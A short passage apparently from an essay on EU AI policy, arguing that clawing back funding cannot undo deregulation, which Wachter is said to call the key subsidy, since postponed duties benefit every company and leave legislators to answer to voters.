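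Clawing back money also can't undo deregulation, the subsidy that Wachter calls key. When the EU postpones a duty, every company benefits, including those that never applied for funding or made a prediction. The EU can't reimpose the duty only on the company whose chatbot failed to help its pupils. With deregulation, legislators would have to make the prediction themselves before they weaken a law, and answer for it to voters.
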